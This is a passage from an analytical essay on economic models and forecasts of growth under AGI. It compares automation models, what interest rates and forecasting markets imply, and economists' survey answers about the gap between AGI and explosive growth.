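β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Davidson and colleagues used a value of 3.1 for research across the economy. At that value, with half of research automated, machines would have to do at least 84% of production for output to become infinite. If they did all research, 68% would be enough. Korinek and Suh prove this only for an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, but in a simulation with harder substitution, output also becomes infinite shortly after year 10. Wages rise with output because, although a worker still earns no more than a machine, better technology keeps raising what a machine earns.

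The paper has no version that combines these two extensions. The authors expect automated research to speed up growth and fixed inputs eventually to slow it down, but the model doesn't show how much time would pass between the two, which would matter greatly to anyone who lives on wages.

In the third extension, society reserves some jobs for people. To maximize wage growth, a government would leave automation unrestricted for the first 14 years of the twenty-year scenario, then limit it to about 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Wages would then keep growing instead of collapsing. The policy reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually it prevents almost all the growth in output that full automation would have added. A government might therefore find the policy easy to adopt but increasingly hard to keep.

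The results above assume that all workers are identical. If workers differ in the hardest task they can do, automation reaches them one group at a time. Wages keep rising for the shrinking group who can still do tasks that machines can't, while everyone else is paid what it costs to use a machine for the same work.

### An economy that grows with its computers

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that a finite amount of computation can do every kind of work and that the economy's computing power grows without limit. The first assumption means that the paper, like the AGI scenarios, takes AGI as given. The results describe where the economy ends up but not when.

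He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, while supplementary work, such as hospitality or live performance, does not. Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay human, because automating it would use computing power that is worth more elsewhere.

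After that, people and computers simply add up. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work:

- output = A × (computing power + computing power needed to replace all workers)

A is the amount of output that one unit of computing power produces. A worker earns what it would cost to replace her with computers. If replacing a surgeon takes ten times as much computation as replacing a bookkeeper, the surgeon earns ten times as much. But neither wage rises as the economy builds more computers and output grows.

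The share of income going to workers shrinks accordingly. Suppose there are four billion workers and a brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, the lower of Restrepo's two reference values. Replacing all the workers would take about 40,000 times the 10²¹ operations a second that he gives for all of today's computers. If computing power doubled every seven months, as the stock of AI chips has done recently, it would reach that level in about nine years. If AI could do every kind of work by then, workers would receive at most half of all income. Less than six years later, they would receive about 0.1%.

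Restrepo's long-run growth differs from Korinek and Suh's because he assumes the growth of computing power, while they derive the growth of capital from what households save. In his economy output grows exactly as fast as computing power. If computers also do research, it grows faster:

- growth of output = growth of computing power × (1 + 1/β)

If β is 3.1 and computing power grows by 10% a year, output grows by about 13% a year. The extra 3 percentage points come from better technology, which also raises wages by about 3% a year.

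Restrepo concludes that AGI need not lead to an infinite growth explosion, but growth could still exceed the 30% threshold. By his figures, the world's computing power grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29% a year. If it kept growing at that rate and computers did all the bottleneck work, output would grow by about 38% a year.

Restrepo's model doesn't produce an explosion because it keeps the growth rate of computing power fixed. In the version of Korinek and Suh's model with automated research, extra output buys more machines, which do more research, and growth explodes. Companies pay for chips out of income, so this loop seems more realistic than a fixed rate, at least until energy or land runs short. Restrepo's assumption could still fit an economy where something other than money limits how fast people can build computers.

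Restrepo shows that total wages never fall below their level before AGI, whereas Korinek and Suh have them collapsing, but the two results measure wages from different starting points. Restrepo argues that workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce as they did before, so no worker would accept less elsewhere. His economy before AGI has no computing power at all. In the first table, the wage is likewise 1.0 when there are no machines and 1.0 again after full automation. The collapse is a fall from the higher wages that machines made possible in between. Workers today are in that middle stage, so Restrepo's guarantee doesn't protect their present wages. He also points out that it fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for land or other scarce inputs.

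His account of the transition helps explain when wages fall suddenly. If AI learns to do tasks faster than the economy can build computers, firms automate each task only when they can spare the computing power, and total wages rise smoothly towards their long-run level. If computers are plentiful and automation has to wait for new algorithms, firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it. People whose work AI can't yet do earn a large premium, which they lose as soon as AI can do that work. A forecaster who expects AGI soon might expect either pattern, depending on whether chips or algorithms are harder to get.

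### Putting calendar years on the scenarios

Korinek and Suh count years from the start of a simulation. Other writers convert these to calendar years, which makes the scenarios look more like forecasts than they are.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) turns the twenty-year scenario into a path for world GDP per person. Growth follows its historical trend of 2.07% a year until the end of 2025, rises in a straight line to 18% by 2045, and stays there. World GDP per person in 2045 is then about seven times its 2025 level, compared with about 1.5 times on the old trend. The scenario is reasonable as one of the paper's five illustrations of how widely views differ, but the 2045 date comes only from adding twenty years to the starting point.

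The straight line is also their own addition. In the original equations, the first year of automation alone raises output by about 4%, before anyone builds a new machine, while the line starts at 2% to 3%. On the line, growth passes 10% around 2035, a decade before AGI. Readers could easily mistake this for a finding that growth accelerates long before AGI, but it results from drawing a straight line between two points.

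The GDP path also leaves out wages. Income per person rises steadily, while in the underlying scenario most people's pay falls by more than half before 2045. O'Neill and colleagues discuss inequality and job losses elsewhere in the paper, but the GDP path doesn't include them.

They also use the same path up to 2030 for a scenario in which AI kills everyone in 2031, taken from Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky remarked that growth would stay at 5% until the end. The borrowed path gives a similar 5–6% in 2030, but it doesn't show how an economy would behave on the way to extinction, because Korinek and Suh calculated it for households saving for a long and prosperous future.

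*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) includes a table that lists Korinek and Suh's twenty-year scenario alongside forecasts from Goldman Sachs and the OECD. The table gives the scenario 18% extra growth a year and an 85% fall in wages. The 18% is total growth, so the extra growth is about 16 percentage points. The 85% fall comes from a separate example with an elasticity of 0.2, and wages in the simulation itself end about 64% below where they started. The table also doesn't show whether each study predicts AGI or assumes it. Goldman Sachs estimated the effects of generative AI spreading through firms, whereas Korinek and Suh worked out what would follow if machines could do everything.

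An advantage of calendar years is that events can contradict them. Counting five years from May 2023, when Hinton made his estimate, puts AGI in May 2028 and the collapse in wages around May 2026. That collapse has not happened. AGI could still arrive by 2028, because the scenario also assumes that automation advances at a steady pace and that firms use each new ability at once. Anyone who expects AGI by then has to drop at least one of those assumptions or believe that people are much scarcer relative to machines than in the model.

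## Working backwards: what growth forecasts and market prices imply about AGI dates

The models so far start from an assumption about AI and derive output. Some forecasters have only a growth forecast, or a market price that depends on expected growth, and must infer the date of AGI from it. This is harder because the date of faster growth depends on two unknowns, the date of AGI and the implied gap between AGI and faster growth.

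### One forecast, two unknowns

Suppose an economist expects world output to grow at about 3% a year until 2060. She may think AGI won't arrive until 2070, or that it will arrive in 2035 but raise output only slightly because customers and governments keep many tasks for people. Or she may expect AGI in 2035 and enormous gains that firms take thirty years to realise. We can't tell from her growth forecast which of these she believes.

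With probabilities, the ambiguity becomes simple arithmetic. If only AGI could cause explosive growth, then:

- chance of explosive growth by a date = chance of AGI by that date × chance that explosive growth follows in time

If someone gives explosive growth by 2060 a 5% chance and thinks it is 50% likely to follow in time if AGI comes, her forecasts imply a 10% chance of AGI by 2060. If she thinks it is only 10% likely to follow in time, they imply a 50% chance of AGI by 2060. The table shows the implied chance for other combinations.

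| Chance that explosive growth follows AGI in time | Explosive growth 2% likely | Explosive growth 5% likely | Explosive growth 20% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 10% | 40% |
| 25% | 8% | 20% | 80% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% | Impossible |
| 5% | 40% | 100% | Impossible |

The impossible cells combine beliefs that contradict each other. For example, a forecaster who gives explosive growth a 20% chance can't also believe that it follows AGI only 10% of the time.

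If something other than AGI could cause explosive growth, the implied chance of AGI falls. With a 1% chance of explosive growth in a world without AGI, the 10% in the example becomes about 8%. And if explosive growth always comes ten years after AGI, a growth forecast for 2060 implies nothing about AGI after 2050.

Many published growth forecasts contain no AGI date to recover, because their authors chose the AI's abilities in advance. Cunningham lists forecasts that AI will add between 0.07 and 30 percentage points to annual growth. One of them, from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, is that AI will raise GDP by only 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. The calculation assumes that firms will profitably automate only 23% of the tasks AI could affect, so it does not imply that AGI is more than fifty years away. High forecasts can mislead too. The GATE model produces average American growth of 30%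 a year over the next ten years with some reasonable settings, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he does not expect this.

### Extrapolating world output

The 2047 date for infinite output comes from Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Roodman fitted a model to estimates of gross world product (GWP) from 10,000 BCE to 2019, a period in which the economy tended to grow faster as it got larger. In the model, the growth rate can rise with the size of the economy, and random shocks represent events such as the Black Death. The fitted model's median year for infinite output is 2047, and the 95% confidence range for that median is 16 years either side.

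Roodman shows that standard economic theory can produce such a curve if the economy reinvests in technology as well as in workers, skills and machines. Suppose each of these starts at one unit, output is also one unit, and investment doubles each of the four in a generation. Twice the workers, skills and machines with twice the technology produce four times the output. The next generation can therefore invest four times as much, which triples each of the four, from two units to six, and raises output ninefold.

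The date when growth passes 30% is more useful than the date when it becomes infinite. On the smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047, growth passes 30% around 2040. A forecaster could estimate the date of AGI by subtracting the implied gap between AGI and 30% growth. Davidson's gap of minus two years would put AGI in 2042, and a gap of nine years, the long end of the slow-adoption example, would put it in 2031.

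But Roodman fitted the curve only to output figures, so its date doesn't depend on any evidence about AI. He brings in AI only when interpreting the result, as the most plausible cause of another economic explosion. Davidson's account of why growth levelled off after 1880 makes it nearly circular to infer an AI date from the curve. If richer families broke the feedback loop by having fewer children, growth will return to the curve only if something like AI replaces the missing researchers, so a forecaster who expects it to return is already assuming AI or something like it.

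World output is also falling behind the curve. On the curve, output would be growing by about 9% a year in 2026 and would already be about 68% larger than in 2019. Growth of 3% a year since 2019 would have made it about 23% larger. Roodman found that growth since 1990 had been slower and steadier than his model predicts. The 16-year range reflects only uncertainty about the median within his model. It leaves out random events that could move the date away from that median, and the possibility that the model is wrong.

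An earlier extrapolation failed in the same way. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve to world population since the birth of Jesus and, apparently as a joke, predicted that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, the population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

### Real interest rates

Bond prices depend on what investors expect over the coming decades, so they might contain a forecast of AI's effects. In an essay of January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that they do. If people expect to be much richer in thirty years, they have less reason to save now, and borrowers must offer higher interest to attract money. The simplest version is:

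- real interest rate = time preference + curvature of utility × growth of consumption

The real interest rate is the interest rate minus inflation. Time preference measures how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and includes the chance that they will not be alive later. Curvature measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. At a curvature of 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich.

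With a time preference of 1% and a curvature of 1, 2% growth implies a real interest rate of 3%, and 30% growth implies 31%. The real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and his colleagues conclude that either markets don't expect AI to transform the economy in the next few decades, or markets are badly wrong and investors could profit by betting on higher rates.

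Their fuller model allows for uncertainty. Growth stays at 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives. Then there is a 15% chance that humanity dies out and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30%. The table shows how much different forecasts would raise the 30-year real rate.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
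| 45% by 2043 (based on Cotra's estimates) | 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 |

In the last two rows, the same yearly chance continues after the stated date, so transformative AI is 88% and 98% likely within thirty years. This matters because after thirty years of 30% growth, people would be about 2,600 times richer, and a payment from the bond would be worth almost nothing to them. Almost all of the bond's value to investors therefore comes from futures in which growth stays normal. If they gave even odds that explosive growth was about to begin, the bond's price would roughly halve, which would add only about 2.3 points a year to a 30-year rate. Someone who gives even odds to transformative AI arriving within five years or never should expect a rise of about that size, not 13 points.

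Ordinary errors and events can easily hide an effect that small. With no prospect of transformative AI, the model predicts a real rate of 2.8%, 1.2 points above the actual rate at the end of 2022. A 30% chance of explosive growth would raise the rate by as much as that error. During 2022, the 30-year rate rose by two points, as much as a 45% chance of explosive growth would have raised it, but Chow and colleagues attribute the rise mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. So the rates of 2022 were good evidence that investors did not consider explosive growth nearly certain within a few decades, but poor evidence of whether they gave it a 5% or a 30% chance.

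Even if we interpreted interest rates correctly, we could infer only expectations about growth from them, not the date of AGI. In the same model, a 50% chance that growth rises to 5% has about the same effect on the 30-year rate as a 30% chance that it rises to 30%. If AGI arrived next year but took more than thirty years to affect consumption, the rate would not change. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) overlooks this difference between AGI and growth when it calls a one-year real rate of 1.2% utterly at odds with AGI within twenty years. In the simple formula, a one-year rate depends on growth over the coming year, so it would be just as low if AGI were fifteen years away.

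Other models allow distant AI to affect short-term rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that households with more wealth when AI arrives will control more of its labour. In the model, households compete to build wealth beforehand, which raises one-year rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without that competition. If this model is right, low short-term rates are stronger evidence against early AGI than the simple formula implies.

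### Do rates rise with expected growth?

The formula has some support in the data. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) compares long-term real rates with professional growth forecasts, using survey data from 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, averaging about 0.5. At that average, if growth were certain to rise from 2% to 30%, rates would rise by about 15 points instead of 28. Growth forecasts explained between 1% and 27% of the variation in rates, so most of it had other causes. All of the evidence comes from ordinary changes in growth, which are far smaller than an acceleration to 30%.

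Even in theory, faster expected growth need not raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a blog post, objects that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues accept a version of this objection. If AI keeps creating new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar stays valuable however rich they become, so they keep saving. The same happens if people care only about how their income compares with other people's and everyone's income rises together. Uncertainty can also lower rates, because people save more when they fear ending up poor.

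Extinction risk should also raise rates, because nobody needs savings after extinction. Direct evidence is scarce, but Chow and colleagues cite studies showing that individuals plan less for a future they don't expect to see. In Malawi, a new AIDS therapy lengthened lives, and people saved more and invested more in education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But investors who worry about an AI disaster that most people would survive have a reason to save more, which lowers rates. The effects of the two fears on bond prices could cancel out.

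### Who sets the price of safe bonds

The formula treats the economy as one household, but if AI enriches only the owners of technology companies, most people will still want to save. Chow and colleagues reply that the wealthy have the most influence on asset prices, and that growth of 30% would have to benefit the whole economy.

A later model contradicts the reply about the wealthy. In another paper by Maresca, whose abstract is reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The gains go to people who hold risky assets such as shares. The people who set the price of safe bonds may expect their wages to lose value, so they save more. Maresca warns against using long-term bond yields to judge whether markets expect transformative AI.

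*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests how bonds react to news about AI. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around these dates, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their AGI date earlier, and yields barely moved around the other 13.

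This is the opposite of what the simple formula predicts. Taken literally, the formula would imply that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year, and all 30 together by about 1.5 points. Investors may instead have become less worried about extinction, but that alone would have moved the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds in step, since extinction makes both worthless. At longer maturities, the two prices moved differently.

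Andrews and Farboodi find the implied changes in belief surprisingly large, and they consider other explanations besides Maresca's. One is that AI may enrich wealthy households that save much of their gains, which would push rates down. Another is that AI may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, although the price of insurance against an American default showed no strong pattern around the releases.

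The finding holds when any single release is removed, but it rests on few events. After correcting for the number of comparisons, one of the two statistical tests is no longer significant at the 10% level over the longest window. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fall after companies release closed models but rise after they release open ones, whose weights anyone can download, and that the combined effect is hard to distinguish from zero.

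It is unclear whether expecting AGI raises or lowers real interest rates, so a low real rate is not a reliable sign of a late AGI date. Low rates are still hard to reconcile with the view that investors already expect 30% growth, because the theories that explain falling rates have so far dealt with smaller accelerations or with shifts in who owns the wealth.

Corporate investment, another market signal, points the other way. According to Andrews and Farboodi, a 2026 paper by Wachter and Wachter argues that heavy AI spending by American technology companies implies high expected growth, though with large uncertainty. That spending is still far below what GATE's planner would choose, so it can look like evidence for or against early automation, depending on the model.

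### When the definition already contains the growth

Some forecasters avoid the conversion by defining transformative AI by its effect on the economy. Chow and colleagues define aligned transformative AI as technology that causes world growth above 30% a year. The gap between transformative AI and explosive growth is then zero by definition, because AI that can do every task doesn't count as transformative until growth responds. In a footnote, they say that defining it as AI that can do all cognitive tasks would make no important difference, because such AI would plausibly speed up growth rapidly, but this is the step most in dispute.

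The choice of definition can move the date of transformative AI by decades. If AI can do every task in 2035 but growth doesn't pass 30% until 2055, transformative AI arrives in 2035 under a definition based on ability and in 2055 under one based on growth. Bond prices based on a correct forecast of slow growth until 2055 would indicate the growth date but not when AI could do every task.

Defining transformative AI by economic growth also builds in an assumption about how AGI affects growth. Davidson reports that Cotra, who defined transformative AI by growth of roughly 20–30% a year, gave it about a 50% chance by 2050 and 80% by 2100. If only AGI could cause such growth, the second figure requires at least an 80% chance that growth follows AGI in time, even if AGI itself is certain. But her model estimates when developers could afford enough computation for human-level AI, which alone can't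 justify that assumption about growth. A reader who accepts her estimate of when the technology arrives but doubts that it would cause such growth should lower the probability of fast growth without changing the date of AGI.

### Questions on forecasting platforms

Metaculus avoids the definitional problem by asking about AI and growth separately. For growth, it asks in which year world output will first exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, which is Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth. Andrews and Farboodi report that the growth question had 144 forecasters in June 2026, compared with more than 1,900 for the site's question on the first general AI system.

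Subtracting a median AGI date, such as the site's 2032, from the median date for explosive growth would not reliably give the implied gap between the two events, because the two groups of forecasters may hold different views. Medians can also mislead within a single group. Suppose forecasters give a 45% chance that explosive growth begins by 2035 and a 55% chance that it never happens. Their median answer is "never", even though they expect any explosion to follow AGI within a few years.

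Probabilities are easier to compare. A third Metaculus question asks whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, and Andrews and Farboodi report that its forecast has consistently exceeded 95% since autumn 2023. If that is right, the chance of explosive growth by some later date is nearly the same as the chance that it follows AGI by then. A forecaster who accepts the 95% and gives explosive growth by 2060 a 30% chance therefore thinks AGI has about a one-in-three chance of causing it by then, so her doubt is almost entirely about AGI's economic effects.

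Forecasts of growth and AGI dates can seem inconsistent when they come from different people. Chow and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of European economists in which 64% said AI would raise world growth to 4–6% over the next decade. They also cite a survey in which the median economist expected human-level machine intelligence after 2070. Together, these answers suggest that growth will accelerate decades before AGI. A simpler explanation is that the first survey offered only broad ranges, since many who chose 4–6% commented that they expected a smaller increase.

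The survey by Karger and colleagues comes closer to letting us convert growth forecasts into AGI dates, because it asked economists to forecast growth assuming a given level of AI ability. Under that assumption, they forecast growth of about 3.5% a year by 2050, so even a very early AGI date would barely change their forecasts. We therefore can't infer from those forecasts when they expect AGI.

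## Why modellers and economists derive different gaps

Models that take an AGI date as given mostly produce very fast growth within a few years of that date, and some produce it earlier. Most economists do not expect such growth. They may doubt that AI will become capable enough, or that capable AI would speed up growth that much. The best evidence on which doubt matters more comes from a survey by Karger and colleagues, which asked about the two separately.

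### Growth forecasts with AI's abilities held fixed

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 people working on AI in companies or think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments), and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast growth in the United States and spent an average of eight hours on the survey.

Respondents read three descriptions of AI in 2030. With slow progress, AI does half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it does nearly all of the jobs that take five days, and robot taxis can drive anywhere a person can. With rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and research that used to take years takes months or days. They said how likely each scenario was, then forecast growth under each and overall.

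| Group | Average chance of rapid progress | Growth in 2045–49, overall forecast | Growth in 2045–49 if progress is rapid | Middle half of forecasts if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.0–4.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 16% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 3.1–10.0% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 2.6–5.0% |
| General public | 18% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 3.1–7.0% |

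Economists gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61% chance but expected growth of only 2.5% a year, barely above the recent 2.4%. These answers are consistent. For the late 2040s, the median economist forecast growth of 2.0% with slow progress, 2.8% with moderate progress and 3.5% with rapid progress. Weighting these forecasts by the average probabilities gives 2.6%, close to the 2.5% they expected overall. An economist who became certain of rapid progress would raise her forecast by only about one percentage point.

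The median economist's own 80% range for growth after rapid progress was 1% to 7%. The AI experts disagreed much more among themselves, and a quarter of them expected growth of 10% or more, but no group's median was close to 30%.

Economists who thought rapid progress was twice as likely still forecast similar growth if it happened. In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a separate group of experts who answer monthly surveys, received a shorter version of the questions. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey, but forecast growth of only 4.0% if it happened. The panel's computer scientists forecast 5.5%.

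The main sample may not represent the profession well. Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, and just two of the 69 economists came from the group the researchers had classed as well known. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and continent changed the results little.

### The reasons economists gave

Economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption, comparing AI to electrification, cars and personal computers. Some pointed out that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. According to Karger and colleagues' summary, several also doubted that any developed country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Others expected an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars or climate change to offset part of AI's contribution.

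That last group of reasons explains why forecasts are low in every scenario, but it does little to explain why rapid AI progress adds so little to growth, since the population ages just as fast when progress is slow. The small difference between scenarios is therefore mainly due to adoption and construction times.

Respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 expected AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs within a few years. Some questioned whether American GDP would still be a useful measure, or whether the United States would still exist.

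### How much of the disagreement is about AI

Karger and colleagues also measured how much of the disagreement is about AI's abilities and how much is about their effects. They illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid AI progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't, for an overall forecast of 4.4%. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%, for an overall forecast of about 2.8%. If B accepted A's 40%, B's forecast would rise to 3.8%. That would close about two-thirds of the gap, so the two disagree mainly about how likely rapid AI progress is.

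For the real respondents, the researchers fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers and combined the slow and moderate scenarios into one. They then divided the total variance of the forecasts (the average squared distance from the mean) into four parts. The variance of the economists' growth forecasts divides as follows.

| Source of variance | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
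| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from individual uncertainty. About 98% of the variance that reflects disagreement between people concerns the effects of AI. Different views of these effects typically move an economist's forecast for 2025–29 by about 0.6 percentage points, compared with less than 0.1 for different views of AI progress.

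The second number is small partly because economists expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. The number is roughly that extra growth multiplied by the spread in their probabilities of rapid progress, about 8 points. If everyone agreed that rapid progress would raise growth from 3% to 30%, the same spread would move forecasts by more than 2 points, and disagreement about AI would account for most of the disagreement about growth. The survey shows that AI timelines aren't the main reason economists disagree about growth, but it can't show that timelines are unimportant to people who think AGI would transform the economy.

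Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about AI, because economists who expect slow progress and those who expect moderate progress count as agreeing. Judging by the survey's medians, this hidden disagreement probably accounts for less than a tenth of the disagreement assigned to economic effects. A bigger worry is that respondents may have imagined different AI systems under the same label. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this could weaken their conclusion, though they found the written explanations broadly consistent.

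### Why published forecasts suggest the opposite

Karger and colleagues contrast their result with Cunningham's conclusion that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He has a good case if the question is why published forecasts differ. In his table of 14 forecasts, the estimates are higher where AI is assumed to be more capable. Goldman Sachs forecasts about 1.5 extra points of growth a year, assuming that AI can do only tasks of middling difficulty and no physical or outdoor work. In 2023, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek assumed that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive. Since those workers produce about 60% of output, the gain is 18% over ten years, and faster innovation adds another point of growth a year.

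Korinek also co-wrote the 2024 scenarios in which growth reaches 18% a year. The two forecasts, made ten months apart, differ because the first concerns AI that helps people work and the second concerns machines that can do everything, not because he changed his mind about economics.

AI Frontiers compares that 18% with Acemoglu's low estimate and calls the difference 25-fold, but it gets this figure by dividing an annual rate by a ten-year total. When both figures are annual, the difference is more than 200-fold. Most of the difference comes from how much work each author thinks AI can take over. Acemoglu doubts that AI will soon learn tasks without a clear measure of success, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class, while Korinek ranks tasks by difficulty and assumes AI will keep moving on to harder ones.

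Cunningham's comparison can't show what the low forecasters would predict if they assumed AGI, because none of them modelled it. When the survey asked economists to assume something close to AGI, they still forecast growth of 3.5%. Differing assumptions about AI can therefore explain most of the range of published forecasts even when forecasters also disagree widely about economics.

People who study AI progress also disagree with one another, even when they agree on definitions. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often forecast very different dates for AGI. Agreeing on a date would still not settle how to convert it into a growth forecast.

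### The assumptions side by side

The next table lists the main assumptions behind the models and forecasts covered so far. The last column gives the number of years from full automation to 30% growth, where that figure exists.

| Model or forecast | What AI can do | Elasticity between tasks | Adoption lag | Reinvestment | Research by AI | Fixed inputs | Gap to 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
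| Davidson (2023) | All cognitive tasks, on a date set by compute | About 0.67 | None after a year to adjust | Yes | AI chips and software | None | About −2 years |
| GATE, default settings | All tasks, on a date set by compute | 0.61 | None | A planner chooses | AI chips and software | None | −2 to −3 years |
| GATE with its three optional frictions | Same | 0.61 | None | Same, with weaker incentives | Same | None | About 0 |
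| Korinek and Suh, 20-year scenario | All tasks in year 20, by assumption | 0.5 | None | Households choose | Only in an extension | Only in an extension | Undefined; growth settles at 18% |
| Davidson and colleagues (2026) | All software research and 5% of other work; no AGI | 1 | None | Yes | All research | None | Undefined; output becomes infinite within 6 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | Historical pace; no AGI for decades | 0.3 | Included in the historical pace | Yes | Yes, with bottlenecks | None | Undefined; growth 2.5% in 2075 |
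| Acemoglu | About 5% of tasks in ten years; no AGI | Makes little difference | Included in the 5% | Not in the productivity estimate | None | None | Undefined |
| Median economist in the survey | Most tasks by 2030 | Unstated | Probably decades | Unstated | Unstated | Some cite energy and chips | More than 20 years, if ever |

None of the three models that reach full automation includes an adoption lag, while economists mention adoption more than any other factor. The models also differ in so many ways that the table can't show which assumption affects the gap most. Changing one assumption at a time in the earlier formula for the ceiling on output gives a rough answer.

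Suppose the share of tasks that AI does rises linearly from zero to 100% over twenty years, with unlimited AI for each automated task. The baseline uses GATE's elasticity and assumes that displaced workers move to other tasks and the stock of machines and buildings stays the same. The ceiling's growth then passes 30% a year 6.3 years before full automation. This is earlier than in GATE itself because the formula leaves out the time it takes to build things.

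| Assumption changed | When growth passes 30% a year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 6.3 years before AGI |
| Capital grows as fast as output | 9.7 years before |
| AI research adds 5% a year to productivity | 7.7 years before |
| Land and minerals earn 10% of income | 5.7 years before |
| Displaced workers can't change tasks | 3.8 years before |
| The elasticity is 0.3 | 3.5 years before |
| Every firm adopts AI ten years late | 3.7 years after |
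| The AGI date covers only cognitive tasks, and robots finish the rest ten years later | 3.7 years after |
| Automation stops at half of all tasks | Never; growth peaks at 18% |

Adoption, the definition of AGI and whether automation ever finishes have the largest effects. The elasticity moves the date by less than three years, though it gets much of the attention in academic debate. Land and research matter even less for the date, but they largely determine how long fast growth can last. The row for capital probably exaggerates its effect, because at the present ratio of capital to output, capital could grow by 30% a year only if people saved everything they produced.

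The ranking changes if some work always stays human. Suppose AI automates 90% of tasks over twenty years and then no more, in an economy that would otherwise grow by 2% a year. With GATE's elasticity and mobile workers, growth averages about 23% a year over the period. With an elasticity of a third and workers who can't move, it averages about 6%. The elasticity matters a great deal in this scenario, though it matters little when AI is about to remove every bottleneck.

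### A debate between a modeller and an economist

In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy debated these assumptions with Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher at Epoch AI who co-wrote the paper on explosive growth with Erdil. They define explosive growth as at least ten times the rate of the past century, sustained for at least ten years, which means about 20% a year, or a sixfold rise in output over the decade. Assuming that AI can do most or all of the tasks people do, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% and Clancy put it at 10–20%.

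Besiroglu relies on the increasing returns described earlier, which would let growth accelerate once an economy can build digital workers instead of waiting for its population to grow. He adds that growth sped up by similar factors after the invention of farming and again after the industrial revolution, and that several East Asian economies have grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer countries.

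Clancy accepts that AI could create this feedback, so he doesn't call explosive growth impossible. But American income per person kept growing at about 2% a year while electricity, chemicals and computers transformed daily life. He explains this with a version of the argument by Aghion, Jones and Jones that automation at a constant rate keeps growth constant. In his version, machines free just enough researchers each year to make up for discoveries getting harder.

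Besiroglu agrees with Clancy that explosive growth probably needs automation to accelerate or to reach every task. They disagree about how quickly AI would take over the remaining work. Besiroglu expects this to happen much faster than past automation, partly because AI that could do whole jobs would need less reorganisation than earlier machines did. He also notes that the computing power used to train AI had grown about 100-million-fold in ten years. Clancy replies that this increase had not sped up growth. That is a fair warning but weak evidence against the models, which predict little extra growth until AI can do a sizeable share of the work.

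### How many tasks can stay human

Besiroglu thinks explosive growth could still happen even if people kept a quarter of all tasks. As a conservative estimate, he suggests that with 75% of tasks automated, the economy might need ten times as many digital workers to have the same effect as doubling all human labour. The standard formula gives almost exactly that result if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is a third and displaced workers can't move to the remaining tasks. But under those assumptions, even an infinite number of digital workers would only double the effective labour supply.

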